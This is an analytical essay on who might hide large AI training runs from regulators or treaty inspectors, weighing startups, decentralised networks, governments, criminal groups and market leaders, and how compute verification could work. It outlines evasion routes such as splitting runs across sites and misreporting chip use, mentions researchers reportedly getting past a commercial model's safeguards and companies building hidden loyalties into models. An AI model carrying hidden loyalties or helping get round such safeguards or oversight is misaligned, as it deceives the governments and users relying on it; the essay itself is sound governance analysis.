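A startup planning a training run slightly above 10^25 FLOP might want to hide it from the European Commission to avoid paying for adversarial testing, incident reports and extra security. It would gain less by hiding from California, where small companies have lighter duties. Many startups could afford the roughly $21 million of chip time needed to reach the European threshold.

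Ball thinks fixed thresholds will increasingly affect such companies. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold covers more of the industry, so lawmakers have to raise it to spare small developers. Developers also learn to get the same abilities from much smaller models. In Hyperdimensional he compared GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion parameters, with models of 8 billion parameters that matched it on key benchmarks 18 months later. Instead of hiding its compute, a small company can lawfully wait until it can train an equally capable model with less, which will probably keep it below the threshold.

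It may not even need to wait. Suppose a company planned to use 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP and cut this to 9.9 × 10^24. The smaller run would produce a model with about 0.3 per cent higher loss, according to the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their experiments. In the same experiments, training with eight copies raised the loss of the largest model by 1.1 per cent. A company that spread its run over eight sites to avoid attention could therefore end up with a worse model than if it had used slightly less compute. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the experiments used far smaller models.

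The company has other lawful options. It could fine-tune someone else's open model, which usually brings no new duties in Europe if the fine-tuning uses less than a third of the compute used to train the original. It could also tell the Commission about its own model and argue that it poses no systemic risk, or choose not to offer the model in Europe. A secret run would risk a fine of up to €15 million, nearly as much as the chip time cost.

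Trimming works less well for a company that wants to go far above the threshold. Cutting a run from 3 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^25 would raise the loss by more than 5 per cent according to the same formula. But the larger run would cost about $63 million in chip time alone, and a company with that much to spend can more easily afford compliance.

It is unclear whether small companies already keep models just below a threshold. In France, unusually many firms have 49 employees because a set of labour laws applies from 50. A similar cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP would suggest that developers are avoiding a threshold too. However, many models have no compute figure, and outside estimates are so rough that a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could easily be listed at half or twice its actual compute. Even with an exact figure, an observer could not tell whether the developer stopped because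 of the law or because it ran out of money.

### Networks that train in public

The startups behind decentralised training use the technique that worried Ball, and they advertise it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that the most prominent ones had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, including $50 million for Nous Research, $20 million for Prime Intellect and $7.6 million for Pluralis Research. They aim to gather enough compute from the community to train collectively owned, open-source models that rival those of the large companies.

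*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) presents these networks as a third competitor in the race between the United States and China, and one that is catching up faster than either. Jake Brukhman founded the cryptocurrency investment firm CoinFund, and his view is optimistic, given that the networks' largest known run reached about a twentieth of the European threshold. But it illustrates their incentives, since a project that wants to attract investors and volunteers has more reason to exaggerate its compute than to hide it.

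The networks also need publicity to recruit contributors, and contributors who expect payment in tokens want a reliable record of who did what. Even Pluralis, which withheld the complete weights from every participant, described its run in detail, so a network can protect its model from copying and still be open about the compute.

These projects are good evidence against treating decentralised training as a form of concealment. Officials could read about Covenant-72B, which was trained on the machines of at least 70 contributors, but needed intelligence and leaks to learn about chips that DeepSeek allegedly kept at a single site.

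A government may still be unable to stop a run that it can see. In a true peer-to-peer network, new machines join without anyone's approval, contributors verify each other's work, and the remaining machines carry on if one fails. A court order against one contributor would therefore not stop the run. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network could train or run a model with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". The largest runs so far, however, had organisers whom officials could question.

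The AI Act imposes its duties on a provider. If a model came from a network with no organiser, the Commission might treat whoever published the finished weights as the provider, but that person could be anonymous and might have contributed hardly any of the compute. The Commission could then know exactly how much compute the training run used and still have nobody it could require to evaluate the model or pay a fine.

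Lawmakers could try to solve this by making every contributor liable for the whole run. Contributors mostly have no reason to hide their identities today, but this liability would give them one and could push the networks into secrecy, much as Ball feared. The public could also lose some of the benefits that Kryś and colleagues see in decentralised training, such as learning from private data without collecting it in one place and reducing the power of a few large companies.

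### Governments that break an agreement

No treaty limits training compute today. If countries agreed on a limit, a government might break it to gain a military or economic lead over those that complied. That government would then be hiding a run that foreign governments were trying to find.

A government can get far more compute than a startup or a criminal group, because it can use its own data centres and order companies to lend theirs. It also controls much of the evidence, since officials could tell power companies, banks and cloud providers to keep their records secret, and punish employees who talked. Other countries would have to rely on satellite images, spies, defectors and the sales records of foreign chip makers, unless the agreement gave them a right to inspect.

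Scattering a run would therefore help a government more than a company. A company that spreads its chips over small sites still leaves purchase and billing records that its own government can demand. A government hiding a run from other countries is less exposed, because foreign officials cannot demand such records and their satellites are most likely to miss small sites. A country that makes its own AI chips would also avoid leaving sales records abroad. Imported chips would be easier to track, although the smuggling cases suggest that many would still be missing from foreign records.

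A large secret programme can last a long time in a closed country. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975 but kept developing them in secret. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A training run takes months, not decades, so a defector's warning could easily come too late.

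The United States already observes Chinese data centres from abroad. Its officials knew enough, or believed they did, to name Inner Mongolia and Thailand, but they published no technical evidence. Unemployment Labs could publish such evidence only because the Chinese developers had released their models. A government that had broken a treaty would presumably keep its model secret, and other countries would lose that source of evidence.

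A government could also get much of what it wanted without a secret run. It could refuse to join the agreement, or negotiate a definition of training compute that excluded whatever it planned to do. If it only wanted to match a foreign model, it could steal the weights, which would take almost no training compute. A secret run makes most sense for a government that wants to get ahead of everyone else and needs its rivals to keep obeying the limit while it does so.

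### Criminal and terrorist groups

Criminals and terrorists have a strong motive for secrecy, because the police would try to stop them whatever the size of the run. Very few could carry out a large run, which would take thousands of chips for months, skilled engineers and tens of millions of dollars. If they rented the chips, they would have to keep paying companies that record their customers' use.

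How long this remains true depends on how much AI capabilities cost. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, published by the research organisation RAND, models actors who compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then have a reason to acquire it, even if policy doesn't change.

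Suppose a dangerous ability at first requires 10^26 FLOP, or about $210 million of chip time, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After three years it is less than $8 million. A group that valued the ability at $10 million would have no reason to try at the start, but would have one after three years.

Open models lower the price much further. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models. Unemployment Labs estimates that the largest of the clusters behind the Chinese models it examined would cost $150 million to $200 million, yet anyone can download the resulting models. A criminal group could fine-tune such a model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. This fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below any threshold, so the group would have no large total to hide.

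The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a group might want an ability that no open model yet has. It could try to get around a commercial model's safeguards, as researchers reportedly did with Anthropic's models before the Commerce Department's order in June, or wait for an open model to catch up. Either would be cheaper than secretly training a model.

Sytsma concludes that export controls and rules on cloud access can buy time but may not contain a capability permanently. Governments should use that time to develop defences and to control the other things people need to do harm with the capability. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory materials, which would remain scarce after the model became easy to get.

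A rich group with scientific staff could be an exception. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and built its own production plant. A similar group today might be able to pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but it would need a reason to train its own model rather than download one.

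## Does concealment matter most outside the market leaders?

Ball gave only two sentences to the question of who might hide a training run: he did not worry much about the leading companies, but he asked what would happen if some other actor did it. Anyone who concludes from this that governments should worry most about actors outside the market leaders needs a longer argument:

1. Governments already know the market leaders, who gain little by hiding their compute.
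2. Some other actors would gain by hiding theirs.
3. Those actors could gather enough compute for a run worth hiding.
4. A hidden run of that size would matter.
5. So concealment matters most outside the market leaders.

In Hyperdimensional, Ball says he is not worried about the market leaders, but he gives no reason and limits the claim to "the current market dynamic". He explains why startups, universities and Chinese developers would gain from better ways of training across sites, but that benefit is separate from secrecy. He says little about where they would get enough chips and nothing about the harm a hidden model could do. He does not himself conclude that concealment matters most outside the market leaders.

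The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which together show only that concealment outside the market leaders would matter. Showing that it matters most requires comparing it with concealment by a leader.

### What leaders and outsiders would gain

The claim that governments already know who the market leaders are depends on large-scale training being easy to notice. Caputo (2025) points out that scaling up pretraining takes huge amounts of scarce chips and energy, so regulators can trace those resources to the companies that use them. Regulators can also use the size of a run to predict roughly what the model will be able to do, and prepare for it.

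However, a government can know a company well and still know little about its training runs. Anthropic wrote in September that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Public guesses about the compute behind its models were typically too high, and an official who relied on Caputo's second point would have underestimated what those models could do. Even full access may leave a government uncertain. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted from its assessment, and reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

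But METR did see it, and a regulator with legal powers could ask for the same access. So a weaker version of the premise about leaders still holds, which is that officials know whom to ask but not what the answer will be. Whether a market leader would lie depends on what the rules let officials do with a true answer.

Most actors outside the market leaders have an easier way to get what they want than hiding a training run. A startup can make its run slightly smaller, and a criminal group can download an open model, while networks that train over the internet want publicity. Fewer actors would therefore gain by hiding, but the argument needs only a few who have no easier option. The clearest case is a government that has agreed to a limit and wants to get ahead of other governments while they keep to it.

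### Scarce chips and falling requirements

Outsiders are short of chips, which is the main reason to doubt they could carry out a run worth hiding. Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. But it expects models trained on them not to fall very far behind, because better hardware and more efficient methods let developers do more with what they have.

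How quickly this helps outsiders depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard estimate of about threefold a year, based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold a year, using a method that puts many tests on one scale so that models can be compared even if they were never given the same tests.

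Suppose some ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

| Years from now | Compute needed if efficiency triples each year | Compute needed if it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

A developer limited to 10^25 FLOP could reproduce the ability after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. A network the size of the one that trained Covenant-72B would need almost five years at the slower rate and almost three at the faster one. If such networks also grew fivefold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the wait would fall to about two years at the slower rate and 19 months at the faster one.

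MIRI's own estimate is much higher. It looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included later stages of training, and found that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At the 60-fold rate, the developer with 10^25 FLOP would wait less than seven months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected MIRI's method to give figures close to the earlier ones if these models were excluded.

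Both could be right about different cases. Followers can quickly save a lot of compute if the first company to reach an ability wasted a lot, but they have less waste to remove if that company was already efficient, as Anthropic believes it is. The threefold and sixfold rates are probably the better guide for an ability that first appears in an efficient model.

Outsiders may not get even these gains in full. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates improvements that help at any scale from "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs and so would do little for a small developer. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so an outsider may have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows the methods or rediscover them.

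Scarcity therefore delays outsiders more than it excludes them. It hardly delays a company that can pay about $21 million for the chip time to train a model at 10^25 FLOP, but at the frontier it stops almost everyone except a government or another very rich organisation.

### Outsiders arrive later and leaders arrive first

More efficient training helps the leaders too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations that depends on the price of hardware, and those operations produce a model whose performance p depends on the algorithms. If f_h stands for the first step and f_a for the second, then

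p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, who all want to train a model with Capability X. At first none of them can. As efficiency improves, the large investor succeeds first, then the company and finally the individual. By then the same improvements have given the large investor models that are far better than X requires.

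The same happens in the example of the ability that takes 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a leader keeps using 10^26 FLOP on each model and an outsider 10^25. After two years of threefold annual gains, the outsider's run is equivalent to 9 × 10^25 FLOP today, almost where the leader began. But the leader's run is now equivalent to 9 × 10^26, so the leader is still ten times ahead. If the leader also increased its compute fivefold a year, in line with the trend for frontier training, it would be 250 times ahead.

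An outsider's hidden run may matter less because new dangers will usually appear first in the leaders' models. By the time an outsider secretly trains a model with the same ability, other people will have known about the ability for a year or more, and defenders may have better models than the attacker. A company could use its strongest model to find and repair software flaws before someone with a weaker model exploits them. If another developer has already released an open model with the ability, the hidden run adds almost no danger.

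Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why defenders may still lose. Some abilities favour the attacker so strongly that a better model doesn't help the defender much. Even a very capable predictor of protein structures might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker predictor. Performance can also reach a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvements hardly matter. At such a ceiling, followers catch up with the leader in quality, although the leader can still run more copies.

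Some dangerous abilities also take so little compute to train that nobody would need to hide the size of the run. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP, which is a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. A developer of a harmful model of that size might want to keep its purpose secret, but the amount of compute would never attract attention.

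A hidden run by a developer outside the market leaders matters most when it produces a general ability that favours attackers, takes more compute to develop than an ordinary project has, and isn't yet available in an open model. Such a run could happen, but these runs are a much smaller category than all runs above a compute threshold.

Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test for dangerous abilities and share what they find, so that governments can prepare before the abilities spread. Their model can also be used to estimate how much of that preparation time a government loses if a leader hides a run. In the example, if efficiency triples each year, a government has 25 months after the leader's run before the first developer limited to 10^25 FLOP reaches the same ability. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it has 15 months. If the leader concealed the run and the ability for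 a year, the government would lose almost half of that time in the first case and about four fifths in the second.

### How likely it is and how bad it would be

When Ball says he doesn't worry about the leaders, he could mean that they are unlikely to hide anything or that it would do little harm if they did. His reference to the market suggests the first. But a sensible ranking of developers has to account for both, for example by multiplying the chance of a hidden run by the extra harm from the government not knowing about it.

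The figures below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| Invented actor | Chance of a hidden run in a year | Extra harm if it happens | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Small company just above a threshold | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Well-funded project outside the leaders | 4% | 500 | 20 |

Suppose a market leader is twenty times less likely than a small company to hide a training run, but its hidden run would do fifty times as much harm. The leader is then the greater concern, because the greater harm outweighs the lower likelihood. Small companies would be the greater concern if the leader's run did less than twenty times as much harm, or if there were three small companies for every leader and their risks were counted together. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but ranking companies by likelihood alone ignores how much harm each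 hidden run would do.

The well-funded project, which is also not a market leader, comes out worst in this example. "Some other actor" could be a startup saving on legal fees or a government with a secret programme, and it makes little sense to rank them the same. Ball's worry is much more convincing when applied to the government.

A ranking of dangers also isn't enough to decide where a government should spend its next million dollars. Suppose officials already examine the leader closely. Another team of inspectors might reduce the leader's figure by only a tenth, preventing one unit of harm, but halve the small company's, preventing two. Officials could then reasonably assign the new team to small companies while still regarding the leader as the greater danger.

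One reason to give a leader's concealment a high figure is that governments increasingly rely on the leaders' products. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that if everyone could see how companies trained their models, a company would find it much harder to build secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve its own interests, into systems that governments and militaries may depend on. A correct compute total would not reveal such a loyalty, though. An inspector would also have to know what the company trained the model to do.

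### When rules only require reports

Under light duties like those in California, Ball's order is mostly right. A leader has to do some paperwork if it tells the truth, but it puts its relations with investors and officials at risk if it lies. An unknown developer that says nothing may avoid that paperwork with little chance of being found, and the state may not even learn that it exists.

The order matters little in this setting, however, because a report alone doesn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Even *The Closing Window*, which argues for keeping the option of strict limits open, accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may not suit a system based on legal liability or company reports.

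Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise a different problem in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Lawmakers could define training compute in many ways, so companies may have an incentive to game the definition and keep their models just below the threshold. Regulators who know this may respond with audits, which take up both sides' time without making anyone safer. If one of these companies is a market leader, officials would be auditing a developer they already know, and the dispute would be over what counts as training compute.

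### When rules can hold a leader back

Concealment matters more among market leaders than outside them when rules can stop a leading company from doing something it badly wants to do. Such a rule might require approval before a large training run, delay the company's own use of a new model, or cap the compute it spends on research. A leader then has a strong reason to cheat, because any rival that cheats will overtake it. The leader also has far more compute to cheat with than an outsider.

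*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly all such rules depend on knowing what a company does with its chips, including rules that never mention compute. If a company must wait before using a new model internally, an auditor has to check that none of the company's chips is already running it. Lifland therefore wants audited reports on how companies divide their compute, much like those Dean and Larsen propose.

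A company could hide a training run's total compute from auditors by misreporting how it uses the chips they can see or by using chips they don't know about. Spreading the run across sites would help conceal unknown chips but would do little to support a false report. Misreporting may be the easier method for a leading developer, since even a small share of its compute is enough for a large run.

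Lifland adds that watching for large runs isn't enough. If a rule delays training but researchers keep finding better algorithms, the unused improvements pile up. Someone could steal them before officials approve the next run, or the company could make a sudden leap once it is approved. A leader could therefore weaken a slowdown by hiding many small experiments, none of which would come near a compute threshold.

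Lifland rates confidence in these arguments as medium, and no government has yet put such a system into practice. The reversal also depends on the kind of restriction. Leaders become the main concern about hidden compute when a rule limits training or research itself. If officials instead test a finished model and block it because of what it can do, as the US government did in June, the developer gains nothing by lying about how much compute it used.

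A strict rule for leaders might also increase the danger from outsiders. If it slowed the leaders down, a well-funded outsider who ignored it could get closer to the frontier. But outsiders would still start with much less compute, while the leaders could begin cheating immediately.

### When an agreement halts frontier training

An international halt would give leading companies the strongest motive to continue training in secret, but it would also remove most of their means of doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training above one compute threshold, requiring inspectors' approval for runs above a lower one, and leaving smaller runs free from oversight. The leaders' data centres are large and well known, so inspectors would go there first.

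*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a non-specialist, notes that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With the chips powered off, a company would have little chance of using them for a hidden run.

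The main concern would then return to secret projects outside the leaders, using chips that no inspector knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) separates measures for finding such projects from measures for monitoring organisations that governments have already identified as high-risk. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), finding hidden facilities is the part of verification most likely to become unworkable as the permitted amount of compute falls. Controlling the supply of new chips and monitoring known ones should hold up better. Small facilities leave weaker traces, and a determined owner may be able to conceal quite large ones.

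Governments would probably be the most serious suspects. *The Closing Window* warns that a country that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that countries may refuse to let foreigners inspect military data centres even if they have nothing to hide there. A leading company could also join a secret project if its own government protected it. In that case, it would matter little whether the people doing the training used to work for a market leader.

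A halt also removes the leaders' advantage. The performance effect stops, because leaders are no longer allowed to use better methods to train stronger models, but the access effect continues for anyone who cheats. Suppose the halt freezes the best permitted models at the level that takes 10^26 FLOP today, and a secret project can use 10^25 FLOP. The project would match the frozen models in 25 months if efficiency improved threefold a year, or in 15 months if it improved sixfold. After that, it would have the most capable model in the world, and nobody could train a better one for defence without breaking the agreement.

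For this reason, *The Closing Window* proposes restricting research as well as training, including research on more efficient algorithms and distributed training. Pilz and colleagues likewise expect a pause to work only while few actors can train dangerous models, and they doubt that strict global oversight could hold such models back forever.

Even one undetected run could do lasting damage. *The Closing Window* estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but notes that a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights are easy to copy, so other countries could never be sure that every copy had been deleted. Inspectors would then have to monitor a vast number of small clusters instead of a limited number of large ones.

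The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040 but make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. As backslashN understands the plan, publishing the research is safe because every cluster large enough to exploit it would be monitored. A secret project would therefore know the best methods but lack the chips to use them.

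Kaplan's disclosure that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP casts doubt on that reasoning. A reader who replied to backslashN concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long. It is unclear how much shorter the pause would be. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

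### Adapting to hidden runs or preventing them

To address the problem, Ball proposes relying less on thresholds and preparing society for AI that governments don't control. In Hyperdimensional, he recommends treating AI as "a discovery about nature" and adds that governments will be far more capable if they learn to use it well.

Ball's later paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes a spending threshold that puts the leading companies under the most scrutiny, although he worried about them least in 2024. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the main purpose of such rules, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks, as Ball and Ramakrishnan think. New abilities usually appear first at the leading companies, so officials can learn the most there. On this view, society would have to be ready for what other developers do later, whether or not anyone detects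 their training runs.

Advocates of verification see the same weakness in thresholds but conclude that governments should fix it. *The Closing Window* recommends acting soon, while most AI chips are still in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make new ones. If distributed training improved enough to defeat the rules, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or monitor smaller clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip could still work if developers spread training over small clusters.

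These fixes become more intrusive over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it may be difficult to exempt even data centres with a few hundred chips, because developers could combine them and better algorithms make each one more useful. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

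Although their conclusions differ, the two sides therefore agree that verification can't keep a fixed ability out of reach indefinitely, and that adaptation takes time, which verification might provide. Pilz and colleagues recommend overseeing the largest developers at first and preparing for their models' abilities to spread.

They disagree about abilities against which no good defence exists. A government that could build adequate defences within the 15 or 25 months of the example would have little reason to search every small data centre for hidden runs. If it could not build them in time, following Ball's advice would leave it exposed to the first secret project that succeeded. But keeping such an ability out of reach by monitoring compute would mean cutting the permitted amount tenfold every 15 to 25 months, and each cut would bring more universities and ordinary companies under surveillance.
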